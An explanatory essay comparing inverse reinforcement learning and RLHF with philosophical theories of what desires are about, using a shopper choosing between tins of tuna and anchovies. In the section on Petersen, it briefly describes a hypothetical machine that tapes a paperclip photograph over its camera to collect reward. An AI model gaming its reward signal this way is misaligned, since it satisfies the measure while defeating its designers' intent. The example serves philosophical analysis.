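# Preference inference in machine learning as a theory of what desires are about

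## What a desire is about, and how a machine infers it

Preference inference is a family of machine-learning methods that estimate what people want by looking at what they do, what they say, and which options they pick when asked to compare. Engineers use these methods because nobody can write out in advance everything a person cares about, so an AI system needs evidence to learn what the person it serves (its principal) wants. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a program observes behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. This function gives each state, action or outcome a number for how much the person wants it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, and engineers use those comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score outputs by how much people would prefer them.

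Philosophers of mind work on a related question. A desire is always for something, which is called its content. A naturalistic theory of content explains what fixes that content using only non-mental facts, such as causes, correlations and dispositions to behave. Engineers and philosophers both need to link a want to facts about a person that do not already include the want. Engineers need the link to estimate what the person wants, and philosophers need it to explain what is being estimated. Few authors have compared the two approaches, so most of the comparison here is reconstructed from works that cover only one of them.

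### The shopper and the tin

A shopper takes a tin of anchovies off a shelf. He probably wants anchovies, but he may want tuna and have misread the label. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) uses this case to show that the same behaviour can fit more than one set of desires.

Suppose a shopper wants tuna. The content of his desire is the outcome that would satisfy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) reports that, according to most theories, a desire is for a state of affairs even when everyday speech names only an object. In the entry's example, Nora desires tea. Her desire might be for having a cup or for drinking one, and for doing so soon or someday, and there is a fact about which of these four outcomes would satisfy her. Even the right description is incomplete, because she might well protest if the tea turned out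 to be stale or laced with arsenic. The shopper's desire could likewise be for owning tuna or eating it, tonight or eventually.

A desire is satisfied in this sense when the desired outcome comes about, whether or not the person feels satisfied. If someone stirs the anchovies into a stew and the shopper enjoys it without noticing, his desire to eat tuna is still unsatisfied. Shaw (2020), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, argues that the word "satisfaction" covers several distinct concepts. This matters because theorists use intuitions about satisfaction as evidence for what a desire is about.

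A shopper who misreads the label on a tin of anchovies believes that the tin contains tuna. The anchovy tin caused his belief, but the belief is about tuna, which is why it is false. Philosophers call this misrepresentation. Desires need slightly different treatment because they cannot be false. Beliefs resemble declarative sentences, which are true if they describe the world correctly, while desires resemble imperatives, which someone fulfils by changing the world. The shopper's desire for tuna led him to put anchovies in his basket, so a desire can be about something other than what it brings about, much as a belief can be about something other than what caused it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which concerns the beliefs and goals of AI systems themselves, draws a more general version of this contrast between information principles, which tie a state's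 content to its causes, and use principles, which tie it to its effects.

Underdetermination occurs when several incompatible attributions of wants fit all the evidence equally well. Two attributions already fit the single act at the shelf, and others would fit too. He might be shopping for a neighbour, or he might need something flat to steady a table. Further evidence would rule out some of these. If he brings the tin back and complains, the tuna hypothesis becomes more likely.

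### What a theory of content has to deliver

According to Shea's *Naturalising Representational Content* (2013), a naturalistic account is usually required to connect content, in an illuminating way, to properties that are non-semantic, non-mental and non-normative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) divides this work into two questions: why a state has any content at all, and why it has this content rather than another. The tin example raises the second question.

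A good answer has to pick out a reasonably determinate content, and Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, shows how hard that is. A perception that carries the information that a tuba is present also carries the information that a brass instrument is present, even if the perceiver has no idea what a brass instrument is. Ryder calls this the specificity problem. A car's fuel gauge illustrates a second difficulty, the distality problem, because its needle varies with both the fuel in the tank and the current in its own lead wire. Ryder is writing about perception and judgement, but the shopper's desire seems to raise both problems. Whoever gets tuna also gets fish and protein. His reach for the shelf also starts a chain that runs through the tin in the basket and the taste of the meal to some signal in his brain that registers the taste, and any link in that chain could be what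 he wanted.

*Radical interpretation and decision theory*, a critique of one family of naturalistic theories, allows that a person's attitudes may really be vague. If so, a correct interpretation should leave them vague. A theory fails when a person has a definite attitude but the theory can't determine which one it is, even given all the physical facts.

A theory of content must also leave room for error. On the crude causal theory, a mental state represents that a cat is present if and only if nothing but the presence of a cat ever causes states of that type. Suppose a small fox causes Joan to think there is a cat. Since a fox can cause the state too, the theory implies that the state means something like "a cat or a small fox", and that Joan has made no mistake. An equally crude theory of desire would be that a desire is for whatever it regularly leads to. If the shopper then misreads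 a label, his desire becomes a desire for tuna or anchovies, which he has satisfied.

The natural repair is to count only the cases where things go well, but it is hard to say which cases those are without circularity. Bright light helps a person recognise a tuba but prevents the same person from recognising a star, so a theorist cannot list the favourable conditions without first knowing what the state is about. Ryder describes this as taking a peek at the content in advance. The same problem arises for the proposal that the shopper wants whatever he gets when he makes no mistake. Taking the anchovies is a mistake only if he wants tuna, and the proposal was supposed to explain what makes it true that he wants tuna.

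### The common form of preference inference

An engineer describes the shopper's case in four terms. The state is the situation he is in, here standing before a shelf with certain tins on it. An action is something he can do there. A policy is a rule that specifies what he does in each state, or how likely he is to take each action. The reward function assigns numbers that represent how much he wants things. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program starts with rewards and learns a policy, whereas in IRL it starts with observed behaviour and infers the rewards.

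Bayes' rule gives the step back its general form:

$$P(\text{reward}\mid\text{evidence}) \;\propto\; P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{reward})\times P(\text{reward})$$

The last term, the prior, is how plausible a candidate reward function was before the shopper did anything. The term before it, the likelihood, is how probable his behaviour would be if that reward function were his. An engineer multiplies the two for every candidate and rescales the results so that they sum to one. This gives the posterior, which is how plausible each candidate is after the evidence. Computing the likelihood requires a rule for how someone with given wants behaves. This rule, the behavioural model, contains the assumptions about the nature of wanting.

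*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) sets the form out with the behavioural model in plain view. It has one group of parameters, θ, for preferences and another, ψ, for how preferences turn into choices. If a candidate pair gives an observed action a probability of 0.3, that decision contributes a factor of 0.3, and the likelihood of the whole dataset D is the product of such factors. With a prior on each group, the joint posterior is

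$$p(\theta,\psi\mid D)\;\propto\; p(D\mid\theta,\psi)\,p(\theta)\,p(\psi)$$

Averaging over ψ then leaves an estimate of the preferences alone, one that carries along the uncertainty about how the chooser chooses.

The usual behavioural model is Boltzmann rationality, which *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes as standard. In the simplest setting, which *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) presents, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its reward times a constant:

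$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta R(a'))}$$

The constant β, the rationality parameter, can be zero or any positive number. If two options are worth 1 and 0 and β is 2, then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, so the chooser takes the better option with probability 7.39/8.39, or about 0.88. At β = 0, both options are equally likely. As β grows, the probability of choosing the worse option approaches zero. Widening the gap in value has the same effect as raising β. If the better option is worth 3 instead of 1, with β still at 2, the chooser errs about once in 400 choices instead of about once in eight. Adding the same amount to both values doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the values.

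In the example of the two tins, whichever fish the shopper wants has a value of 1 and the other has a value of 0. If he takes the anchovies, an observer who began with no opinion either way has a posterior probability of 0.88 that he wants them. De Font-Reaulx imagines an observer with prior information that the shopper hates anchovies. If that observer's prior probability that he wants anchovies is 0.05, the posterior is (0.05 × 0.88) / (0.05 × 0.88 + 0.95 × 0.12), or about 0.28, so a slip is still the better explanation. If he takes anchovies again the following week, the posterior rises to about 0.74.

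That last step depends entirely on the behavioural model. The Boltzmann formula treats each mistake as independent, so two in a row are unlikely. But a shopper who wants tuna and has the two labels the wrong way round will take the anchovies with probability 0.88 every week, exactly like someone who wants anchovies and reads the labels correctly. However often they shop, their choices between these two tins leave the odds between the two hypotheses where the prior set them. Bayesian theory of mind, a modelling approach from cognitive science, handles this by including beliefs as well as values in the hypotheses, with prior information about both. De Font-Reaulx regards that as progress on underdetermination, which seems right, though in this example only the prior can favour one hypothesis over the other.

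An IRL program can also be wrong about what someone wants when that person makes no mistake. De Font-Reaulx describes Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine because she values not having the flu. A program that observes her choice might well assign the reward to being vaccinated. It would correctly predict her trip to the clinic but be wrong about what she ultimately wants, and it would have no basis for inferring that she values being free of flu. De Font-Reaulx presents this as a flaw in how engineers represent values. It also looks very similar to Ryder's distality problem, except that the chain runs forward from the action instead of back from a perception, though that comparison is a reconstruction.

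### A guide to wants, or what wanting is

Suppose a program does all this well, and its estimates of what people want are almost always right. This would support the evidential claim that behaviour is a guide to wants, but it would not show that the program's behavioural model captures what desire is. That requires the constitutive claim that wanting something just is standing in a certain relation to behaviour. Similarly, the height of the column in a thermometer is an excellent guide to temperature, but it is not what temperature is.

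Economists and philosophers have debated a version of this distinction for decades. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, separates an epistemological thesis, that economists should use only choices as evidence, from an ontological one, that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choice. (The epistemological thesis is stronger than the evidential claim, which allows other evidence.) Beck gives two main arguments against the ontological thesis. The first is that an observer needs to know a person's beliefs as well as their choices to infer their preferences. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado cream, an observer who records a preference for wasabi will predict Sam's next meal badly. The second is that if preferring the vegetarian dish were the same thing as choosing it, explaining the choice by the preference would mean explaining the choice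 by itself. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, also reject the behaviourist view and hold that preferences are real phenomena, on a par with electrons in physics.

A defender of a constitutive view can do better than appeal to actual choices. De Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in the bedroom, but has never had to make a choice that shows it. The defender can appeal instead to what a person would do if a scorpion turned up, or to the whole pattern of a person's beliefs, desires and physical make-up, as David Lewis did. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis uses this interpreter to dramatise the question "how do the facts determine these facts?", and is explicit that he is not describing a real task of finding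 out.

An engineer has a real task and only a few of the facts. Using a method that works commits the engineer only to the evidential claim, and some of the technical papers are careful about this. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* describes the premise of RLHF as being that people have a latent reward function, or that this is a reasonable modelling assumption. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) models how people learn what others value. It specifies the problem an observer has to solve but doesn't claim that the brain uses the model's calculations to solve it.

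In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin points out that humans appear to use several systems for learning values. If those systems have different reward functions, nobody has a unique one, and if reinforcement learning is a poor model of human choice, people may have none at all. IRL could still predict people usefully in that case, but the function it recovered would summarize their choices rather than match any single thing in their heads.

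### What "implicit theory" can mean

If engineers don't need to make any claim about the nature of desire, it is not obvious what it means to say that a theory of desire is implicit in their methods. Lewis's account of our common-sense theory of persons offers a model. In his view, that theory makes an empirical claim about how human beings work, and it also implicitly defines its own terms, so that something counts as a person's beliefs and desires only if it more or less conforms to the theory's principles.

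A behavioural model can be read in the same two ways, although Lewis wrote long before IRL existed and the extension is a reconstruction. The Boltzmann formula can be read as an empirical claim that people choose roughly in this way, or as a definition on which a person's reward function is whatever function best fits their choices through the formula. An engineer can accept the empirical claim, or treat it as a convenient approximation, and ignore the definition. So a method's implicit theory is best understood as the link between wants and evidence that would have to hold, at least roughly, for the method's estimates to be correct. Whether that link could also fix the content of a desire is a further question for philosophers.

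Such assumptions are widespread, even when unstated. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists four theses, among them that maximising expected utility characterises rational agency and that an aligned system should maximise the satisfaction of its principal's preferences. According to the paper, most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them.

The Boltzmann link is only partly successful as a candidate theory of content. It allows for error, since the shopper takes the wrong tin 12 per cent of the time without any change in what he wants. But as the swapped labels show, it does not make content determinate by itself. A subtler difficulty is circularity. An engineer records the evidence as "chose the anchovies", which already sorts the options into kinds of fish. Lewis accepts only raw behaviour as data, meaning bodily movements and forces, so he could record that Karl's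 fingers move along a certain path but not that Karl signs a cheque. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* adds that a preference for tea over coffee is itself a state with content, so a theorist who begins from preferences still has to explain what gives them their content. Starting with labelled choices is harmless for an engineer, but a philosopher who did so would be assuming part of what the theory is meant to explain.

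### Petersen's link

Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, is one of the few to connect the two literatures explicitly. Petersen describes three philosophical problems in getting a machine to learn human values. The second is that nobody knows how to determine the content of a system's values from its physical or computational structure, and Petersen identifies this with the philosophers' problem of naturalizing mental content.

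Petersen begins with a frog that snaps up a small dark metal ball flying past. The frog's brain may have been representing a fly, an insect, food, a small dark flying thing, or just a spot on the retina. On the last two readings, the frog made no mistake. Petersen then turns from perception to goals. A machine that gets a reward whenever its cameras show large piles of paperclips tapes a photograph of paperclips over the lens. Its reward signal may have been a badly designed instruction to make paperclips, or an instruction to obtain images of paperclips, which the machine carried out perfectly. Petersen asks which link in the causal chain determines what the goal is about: the designers' intentions far back, the paperclips themselves, or the digital image close to the machine.

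Petersen's answer draws on Daniel Dennett, who doubts that there is any determinate fact about what the frog represents and does not think this matters much. When a creature has more ways of engaging with its surroundings, there are fewer candidates for what it represents. If the frog also needed a signal from infrared sensors before it snapped, "dark moving spot" would no longer explain the snap, and the content would have to be at least "dark, warm moving spot". Petersen treats goals the same way. If the machine's reward depends on the feel of wire passing through it and the sound of clips landing on the pile, as well as on the view from its cameras, it is more plausible that its goal is paperclips.

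This may not be enough. In a footnote, Petersen credits Fred Dretske with the point that as long as a frog has a fixed number of routes to detecting flies, a critic can always say that it represents the disjunction of those routes and not the fly. Dretske's answer is that a creature that learns can keep acquiring new routes, so the critic has no complete list to substitute for the fly. Petersen suggests that richer links to the environment constrain content, but the same footnote opens by saying that they constrain at least our access to it and our attributions of it, "if not the content itself". Petersen thus leaves open whether these links partly constitute the content or are only evidence of it.

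Petersen's second problem also concerns the machine's own values, and *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* likewise applies theories of content to the attitudes of AI systems. Preference inference concerns someone else's values. Petersen discusses IRL separately, as a way for a machine with the abstract goal of doing what humans would find most rewarding to fill in the details from people's behaviour, including their coaching and self-reports. De Font-Reaulx writes about the principal, but takes values as psychological facts and asks how to estimate them. Raising Petersen's second problem about the person being observed is therefore a further step, and a reconstruction. For the shopper, the counterpart of the frog's infrared sensors would be other ways he shows what he wants, such as asking an assistant where the tuna is or pulling a face at the first bite.

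## Rewards inferred from behaviour, and desires as dispositions to act

The shopper at the shelf makes one choice at a time, but most behaviour makes sense only as part of a longer course of action. A man who passes a corner shop, waits at a crossing and climbs a hill probably wants none of these things for their own sake. IRL programs search for rewards that would make the whole walk worth taking. This requires an assumption about how well he plans, and engineers in the early years of IRL mostly worked on weakening it.

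### Ng and Russell's optimal agent

Engineers usually describe a person's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP lists the possible states, the actions open in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. It also has a reward function and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come. The value of a state, given a policy, is the total discounted reward that someone who follows the policy can expect from there on. If P<sub>π</sub> is the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under a policy π, the values V obey

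$$V = R + \gamma P_\pi V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$$

where I is the identity matrix. For a given policy in a given environment, the rewards therefore fix the values.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first IRL algorithms in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assume that the observed behaviour is optimal, which means that no other action would lead, on average, to states of higher value. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the resulting test. When rewards depend only on the state, a reward function makes π optimal if and only if, for every state s and every alternative action a,

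$$\big(P_\pi(s)-P_a(s)\big)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0$$

Here P<sub>π</sub>(s) lists the probabilities of where the person goes next if he follows the policy, and P<sub>a</sub>(s) lists them for the alternative.

Suppose the man passes a corner shop that sells only anchovies and buys tuna in a supermarket two steps further on. With γ at 0.9, the extra two steps multiply the reward for tuna by 0.9², or 0.81. Walking on is optimal only if that discounted reward is at least as large as the reward for anchovies, so if anchovies are worth 1, tuna must be worth at least 1.23. If the program assumes he is less patient, the same walk implies a stronger desire for tuna. With γ at 0.5, for example, tuna must be worth at least 4.

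Many reward functions pass the test, including one that gives every state a reward of zero. Ng and Russell therefore use a linear programme to pick a function under which the observed actions outperform the alternatives by the widest possible margin. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list two additions: a cap on the size of rewards, because the margin could otherwise grow without limit, and a penalty that favours functions with few non-zero rewards.

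Assuming that behaviour is optimal rules out slips. If the shopper chooses anchovies three weeks in a row and tuna in the fourth, all four choices can be optimal only if the two fish have the same reward.

### Bayesian IRL and three tins of anchovies

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), replaced the optimal agent with one who only tends to choose well. In their model, the probability that a person in state s takes action a is

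$$P(a\mid s,R)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*(s,a,R)\big)$$

where Q* is the total discounted reward the person could expect by taking that action now and acting optimally ever after. (They write α for β.) For a choice that ends the matter, such as picking a tin, Q* is simply the reward for the tin, and the model reduces to the Boltzmann formula for single choices.

Evidence accumulates quickly when this model is applied to the tin example. If the values are the same as before, β is 2, and the observer initially thinks the shopper is equally likely to want anchovies or tuna, the odds start at 1 to 1. Each time he takes the anchovies, the odds that he wants them are multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.4, because that choice is 7.4 times more probable if he wants anchovies than if he wants tuna. After three such choices the odds are about 403 to 1, which is a posterior of about 0.998 that he wants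 anchovies, provided he reads the labels correctly. If he takes tuna in the fourth week, the odds fall to about 55 to 1 and the posterior only to 0.98, whereas the same slip ruined the inference that assumed optimal behaviour.

Real problems have far too many reward functions to list, so Ramachandran and Amir take samples. Their program starts from a random reward function and works out the best policy for it. It then tries a small change to the rewards, which it accepts if the new function is more probable given the evidence, and sometimes even if it is less probable. Over a long run, the program visits each reward function roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

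Ramachandran and Amir tested their Bayesian method on randomly generated MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states, using two kinds of artificial demonstrator. One learned by trial and error, and they stopped it a little short of the best policy. The other planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. They did not design either to follow the exponential formula, yet the Bayesian method came substantially closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. This is encouraging evidence that the formula tolerates some error about how people choose. But they could measure how close the method came only because they had written the demonstrators' rewards themselves, and nobody has a list of a human being's true rewards.

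### Maximum entropy and the taxi drivers

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar formula from a different starting point. They describe a route by its features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and take its reward to be a weighted sum of them. The model's routes must have the same features, on average, as the routes people actually took. Many probability distributions over routes meet that condition. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, because it adds no preference between routes beyond what the matching requires. The result is

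$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{\exp(\theta^{\top} f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}$$

where ζ is a route, f<sub>ζ</sub> its features, θ the weights, and Z(θ) the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. To find the weights, the program compares the model's average features with the observed ones. If drivers use more motorway than the model predicts, it raises the weight on motorways.

This formula applies to whole routes, whereas Ramachandran and Amir's applies to one action at a time. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them begin with the same turn. A model of single actions gives each of the two possible first turns a probability of one half, because they are equally good. The route with its own first turn therefore gets one half, and the two that share a turn get one quarter each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route one third.

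The team fitted the model to GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance, on average, with the route the driver took. The figure was 77.3 per cent for a model of single actions and 72.4 per cent for predicting the fastest route.

These figures are weaker evidence of what the drivers want than they seem. Ziebart and colleagues point out that if the drivers' reward is a weighted sum of certain features, a learner that matches the drivers on those features does as well as they do, whatever the weights are. The learner can therefore imitate the drivers successfully even if the weights it infers are wrong.

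Economists independently arrived at the same choice probabilities, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields. In the economists' model, the chooser always takes the best option but responds to considerations that the observer cannot see, whereas in Ramachandran and Amir's model the chooser makes errors. So the 12 per cent of unexpected tins could be mistakes, or choices made for good reasons that the observer has missed.

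### What engineers use now

These three methods are now mostly of historical interest, but their assumptions about behaviour persist. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that most IRL algorithms still assume that people are optimal, Boltzmann-rational, or optimal with a bonus for randomness. The last is the causal-entropy model, which Ziebart and others developed as a successor to the 2008 method because the earlier method favoured risky actions when outcomes were uncertain. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

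The biggest change has been in scale. Rawat and Rust describe a system for Google Maps that fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Systems of this size usually produce a single best guess at the rewards. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep a full posterior while learning from raw images of two Atari games, which no earlier Bayesian method had done. Their program still uses the Boltzmann formula of 2007 as its likelihood. It estimates how good each action is overall, then subtracts the discounted value of what follows to get the immediate reward. This takes much less computation than solving a new planning problem for every candidate reward function.

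The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes how most current algorithms alternate between adjusting the rewards to explain the demonstrations better and adjusting a policy to earn more of those rewards. In adversarial versions, a neural network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the program's, while the program learns to produce behaviour that the network mistakes for the expert's. Engineers now use this approach on language models too. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) presents learning from expert-written answers as an IRL problem, in which the reward must separate those answers from the model's own. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) restrict the reward to a small set of features of each answer, so that people can read what it rewards.

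One experiment in Rawat and Rust's survey shows why engineers infer rewards instead of just copying behaviour. Two programs learned from demonstrations to control a simulated four-legged ant. The experimenters then disabled two of its legs. The program that had only learned to imitate failed completely. The other was designed to separate the reward from the workings of the original body, and it used that reward to learn a new, crawling gait. This separation is guaranteed to work only under restrictive conditions, such as actions having no random effects. But when it works, the same reward produces different behaviour in different circumstances, as a desire seems to do.

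### Desire as a disposition

A shopper who wants tuna will reach for the left-hand tin if he thinks the tuna is there, and for the right-hand tin if he thinks it is there. No particular movement expresses his desire. What the movements have in common is that each would get him tuna if his beliefs were true. The dispositional theory turns this observation into a definition:

- A desire that O is a state disposed to combine with a person's beliefs to cause behaviour that would bring about O if those beliefs were true.
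- A belief that P is a state disposed to combine with a person's desires to cause behaviour that would satisfy those desires if P were true.

The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey, who in the 1920s connected the truth of beliefs with the success of actions. Robert Stalnaker defended a version of both definitions in 1984, and J. T. Whyte developed them into a detailed naturalistic theory in 1990 and 1991. Philosophers call theories of this kind success semantics. *Success Semantics* (Shojaeenejad, 2017) sets out the theory and the main objections to it.

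The definition of desire has four parts, and each has a counterpart in IRL, though the pairing is a reconstruction. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann use "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's reward function into a policy, including the person's biases.

| Part of the definition | Counterpart in IRL | The shopper |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome O | Reward function | Having tuna is worth 1 |
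| The person's beliefs | World model (the assumed effects of actions) | The left-hand tin holds tuna |
| "Combine to cause" | Planner | Picks the action that should lead to tuna |
| The behaviour | Policy | Takes the left-hand tin |

Preference inference matches theories of desire most closely when it infers rewards from behaviour and the theory treats desires as dispositions to act. Dispositions and policies both cover what someone would do in situations that never arise. Two of Ng and Russell's three algorithms start from the complete policy, much as a philosopher might start from all the facts about a person's dispositions. The third starts from a finite set of observed actions, which is all engineers have to work with.

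Outcomes fit the definition less well, because it describes an outcome that either comes about or doesn't, while a reward function assigns numbers to many outcomes at once. If tuna is worth 1, sardines 0.6 and anchovies 0, these numbers don't determine whether sardines would satisfy the shopper's desire or only disappoint him less than anchovies. Adding a constant to all three leaves his choices unchanged, so a reward of zero can't mark the boundary between satisfying and unsatisfying outcomes. IRL recovers how much he wants one thing compared with another. Turning that into a desire with a definite condition of satisfaction requires a further rule, which the standard algorithms do not supply.

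On the dispositional theory, a desire is a real state that helps to cause behaviour, whereas a reward function, as Butlin noted, may only summarise a person's choices. An IRL program would assign the same rewards to two shoppers with the same policy in the same environment, even if quite different mechanisms produced that policy.

Some philosophers reject the dispositional approach altogether. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, describe the view that desire is essentially a motivational state as the main dogma in the philosophy of desire. They retell Warren Quinn's case of a person disposed to switch on every radio he comes across. He doesn't enjoy it, doesn't want to hear anything, and sees nothing good in radios being on. Quinn's intuition is that this person has no desire to turn on radios, and philosophers who think of desires as positive evaluations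 agree. An IRL program trained on his behaviour would assign a high reward to radios being on and predict what he does perfectly. If Quinn is right, a reward function can describe a disposition exactly without describing a desire.

### The circle

The two definitions also have a problem because each relies on the other. What a belief is about depends on which desires it would help to satisfy, and what a desire is for depends on what would happen if certain beliefs were true. Suppose one interpreter says that the shopper wants tuna and believes that the left-hand tin contains tuna. A rival interpreter says that the shopper wants an umbrella and believes that the left-hand tin contains one. Taking that tin would get him an umbrella if the belief were true, so the rival's interpretation satisfies both definitions just as well. The rival can make the same substitution throughout the shopper's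 beliefs and desires, and no behaviour will count against it.

Terms can be defined together, as they are in Lewis's common-sense theory of persons, but only if the relations between the things they name are rich enough to pick those things out. Here, those relations amount to little more than two kinds of state jointly producing behaviour.

Engineers face the same circularity and usually break it by assuming what economists call rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs about the effects of their actions match the actual probabilities. Sometimes they make an assumption about desires instead. In a study of professional tennis that Rawat and Rust report, economists assumed that servers want to win the game, gave winning a reward of 1 and losing a reward of 0, and then inferred what the servers believed about how their choice of serve affected their chances. Either assumption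 is enough for estimation, but neither helps explain content, because each begins with states whose content the investigator has already settled.

### Basic desires and sensory inclinations

Whyte's solution also starts by fixing what some desires are for, but it does so using facts about learning. Whyte holds that a basic desire is for whatever would stop the desire from influencing behaviour, and would do so in a way that reinforces the behaviour that led to it. For example, eating chocolate might end a person's craving for it and make her more likely, when the craving returns, to do whatever got her the chocolate before. The second condition is essential because a blow to the stomach might also end the craving, but it would not teach anyone to seek out another blow.

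Reinforcement of this kind doesn't depend on the content of the person's beliefs, so the theory can start with it. Once some desires have content, the definition of belief can give content to the beliefs that work with them, and those beliefs can then give content to further desires. The rival interpretation, on which the shopper wants an umbrella, fails at the first step because getting an umbrella has never relieved the shopper's hunger.

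But reinforcement doesn't always track what people want. If someone drops a tin of tuna into the shopper's bag unnoticed, the shopper has the tuna he wanted, but nothing he did is reinforced. Shojaeenejad discusses the opposite problem, where imitation chocolate with exactly the right taste, smell and crunch would end a desire for chocolate and reinforce the behaviour that led to it, even though the person wanted real chocolate. Whyte answered by appealing to what would satisfy the desire under normal conditions, but "normal conditions" then needs a non-circular explanation.

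Shojaeenejad answers that the first desires to receive content should be for a person's own experiences, such as a chocolate-like taste rather than chocolate itself. Imitation chocolate is then no counterexample, because it gives the taste that the desire was for. Nor can such a desire be satisfied unnoticed, since the experience itself does the reinforcing, whether or not the person forms a belief about it. A later version of the proposal calls these states sensory inclinations and adds that infants and many animals plausibly have them. In Shojaeenejad's version, sensory desires fix the content of a first layer of beliefs, such as the belief that biting this brown square will produce that taste. Those beliefs fix the content of a second layer of desires, and so on. A desire above the lowest layer is for O if it combines with beliefs to cause behaviour that would make O more probable if those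 beliefs were true. Defining content in terms of probability brings the theory a little closer to IRL, where people maximise expected reward with no guarantee of getting it.

The proposal gives the lowest layer of desires a definite content but makes them all about the person's own states, which is a smaller difficulty than the one it removes. A desire for real chocolate, as opposed to a perfect imitation, has to come from a higher layer, once the person can think about what causes her experiences. The account of how the layers get that far is still mostly a sketch.

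Another way out of the circle is to use the past to determine what a desire is for. According to *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, a desire is for the result that led some selection process to favour it, and a belief is true in the conditions under which the actions it prompts would produce the desired results. This again explains the content of desires before that of beliefs. The selection can be evolutionary, or it can happen within one lifetime, as when a pigeon learns to press a bar for food. In the second case the view is close to Whyte's, except that it identifies what is desired by what has reinforced the behaviour rather than by what would reinforce it.

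### Two senses of reward

Whyte's proposal gives reinforcement a central place in the theory of desire, and reinforcement learning takes its name from the same idea. But "reward" has two senses, and IRL programs don't infer rewards in the sense of what reinforces people. A reinforcing reward makes an agent more likely to repeat what it did to get it. IRL programs infer rationalising rewards, which are numbers in a function under which the agent's behaviour is the best available, or close to it.

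Ramachandran and Amir explicitly leave open how the demonstrator arrived at its policy, and mention reinforcement learning as one possibility. In their experiment with the trial-and-error learner, the two senses coincided because the numbers used to train the demonstrator also defined its best policy. The senses coincide in general only when an agent has learned from a reward signal and has nearly finished learning. Even then, an observer may not be able to recover the signal, because a trainer can add certain patterns of bonus and penalty without changing which policy is best, so animals trained differently can end up behaving identically.

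For people, something can often be a reward in one of the two senses but not the other. A woman who leaves her house to her niece will be dead before the niece moves in, so that outcome cannot reinforce anything she does. Her choice still makes sense if she places a high value on her niece having the house, and an IRL program could infer that she does. Miriam's flu vaccine is a similar case, since an illness she never catches cannot reinforce her trip to the clinic.

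In apprenticeship learning, a program infers an expert's rewards in order to do the expert's job, so the same reward function rationalises the expert's behaviour and reinforces the program's. For example, an engineer might infer a reward function from human-written answers and then use it to train a language model. The function rationalises the writers' behaviour and reinforces the model's, but we can't conclude from this what reinforced the writers.

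### Desire as what makes things rewarding

Some philosophers think that desire consists in reinforcement. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske treats a desire for water as an internal state that makes water reinforcing. While an animal is in that state, getting water makes it more likely to repeat what it has just done. Lauria and Deonna nevertheless list Dretske among those who regard desire as essentially motivational. This is fair in that the state also helps to cause behaviour, but what the desire is for depends on what the state makes reinforcing.

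In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder argues that desire has three faces, motivation, pleasure and reward, and that only reward is essential. On his view, to desire something for its own sake is to have a brain in which representing that thing contributes to the kind of reward signal that drives learning. Motivation and pleasure are typical effects of desire. The theory draws on neuroscience. Lauria and Deonna report that researchers in that field link desire closely to dopamine and to a comparison between expected and actual reward.

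Schroeder's theory handles the case of imitation chocolate well because his signal responds to representations. A person who thinks she is eating real chocolate represents it as real, which triggers the signal, but her desire remains unsatisfied because the representation is false. However, the theory needs a separate account of how representations get their content. Whyte wanted to explain the content of beliefs and desires together, whereas Schroeder explains which of the things we can already represent are the ones we want.

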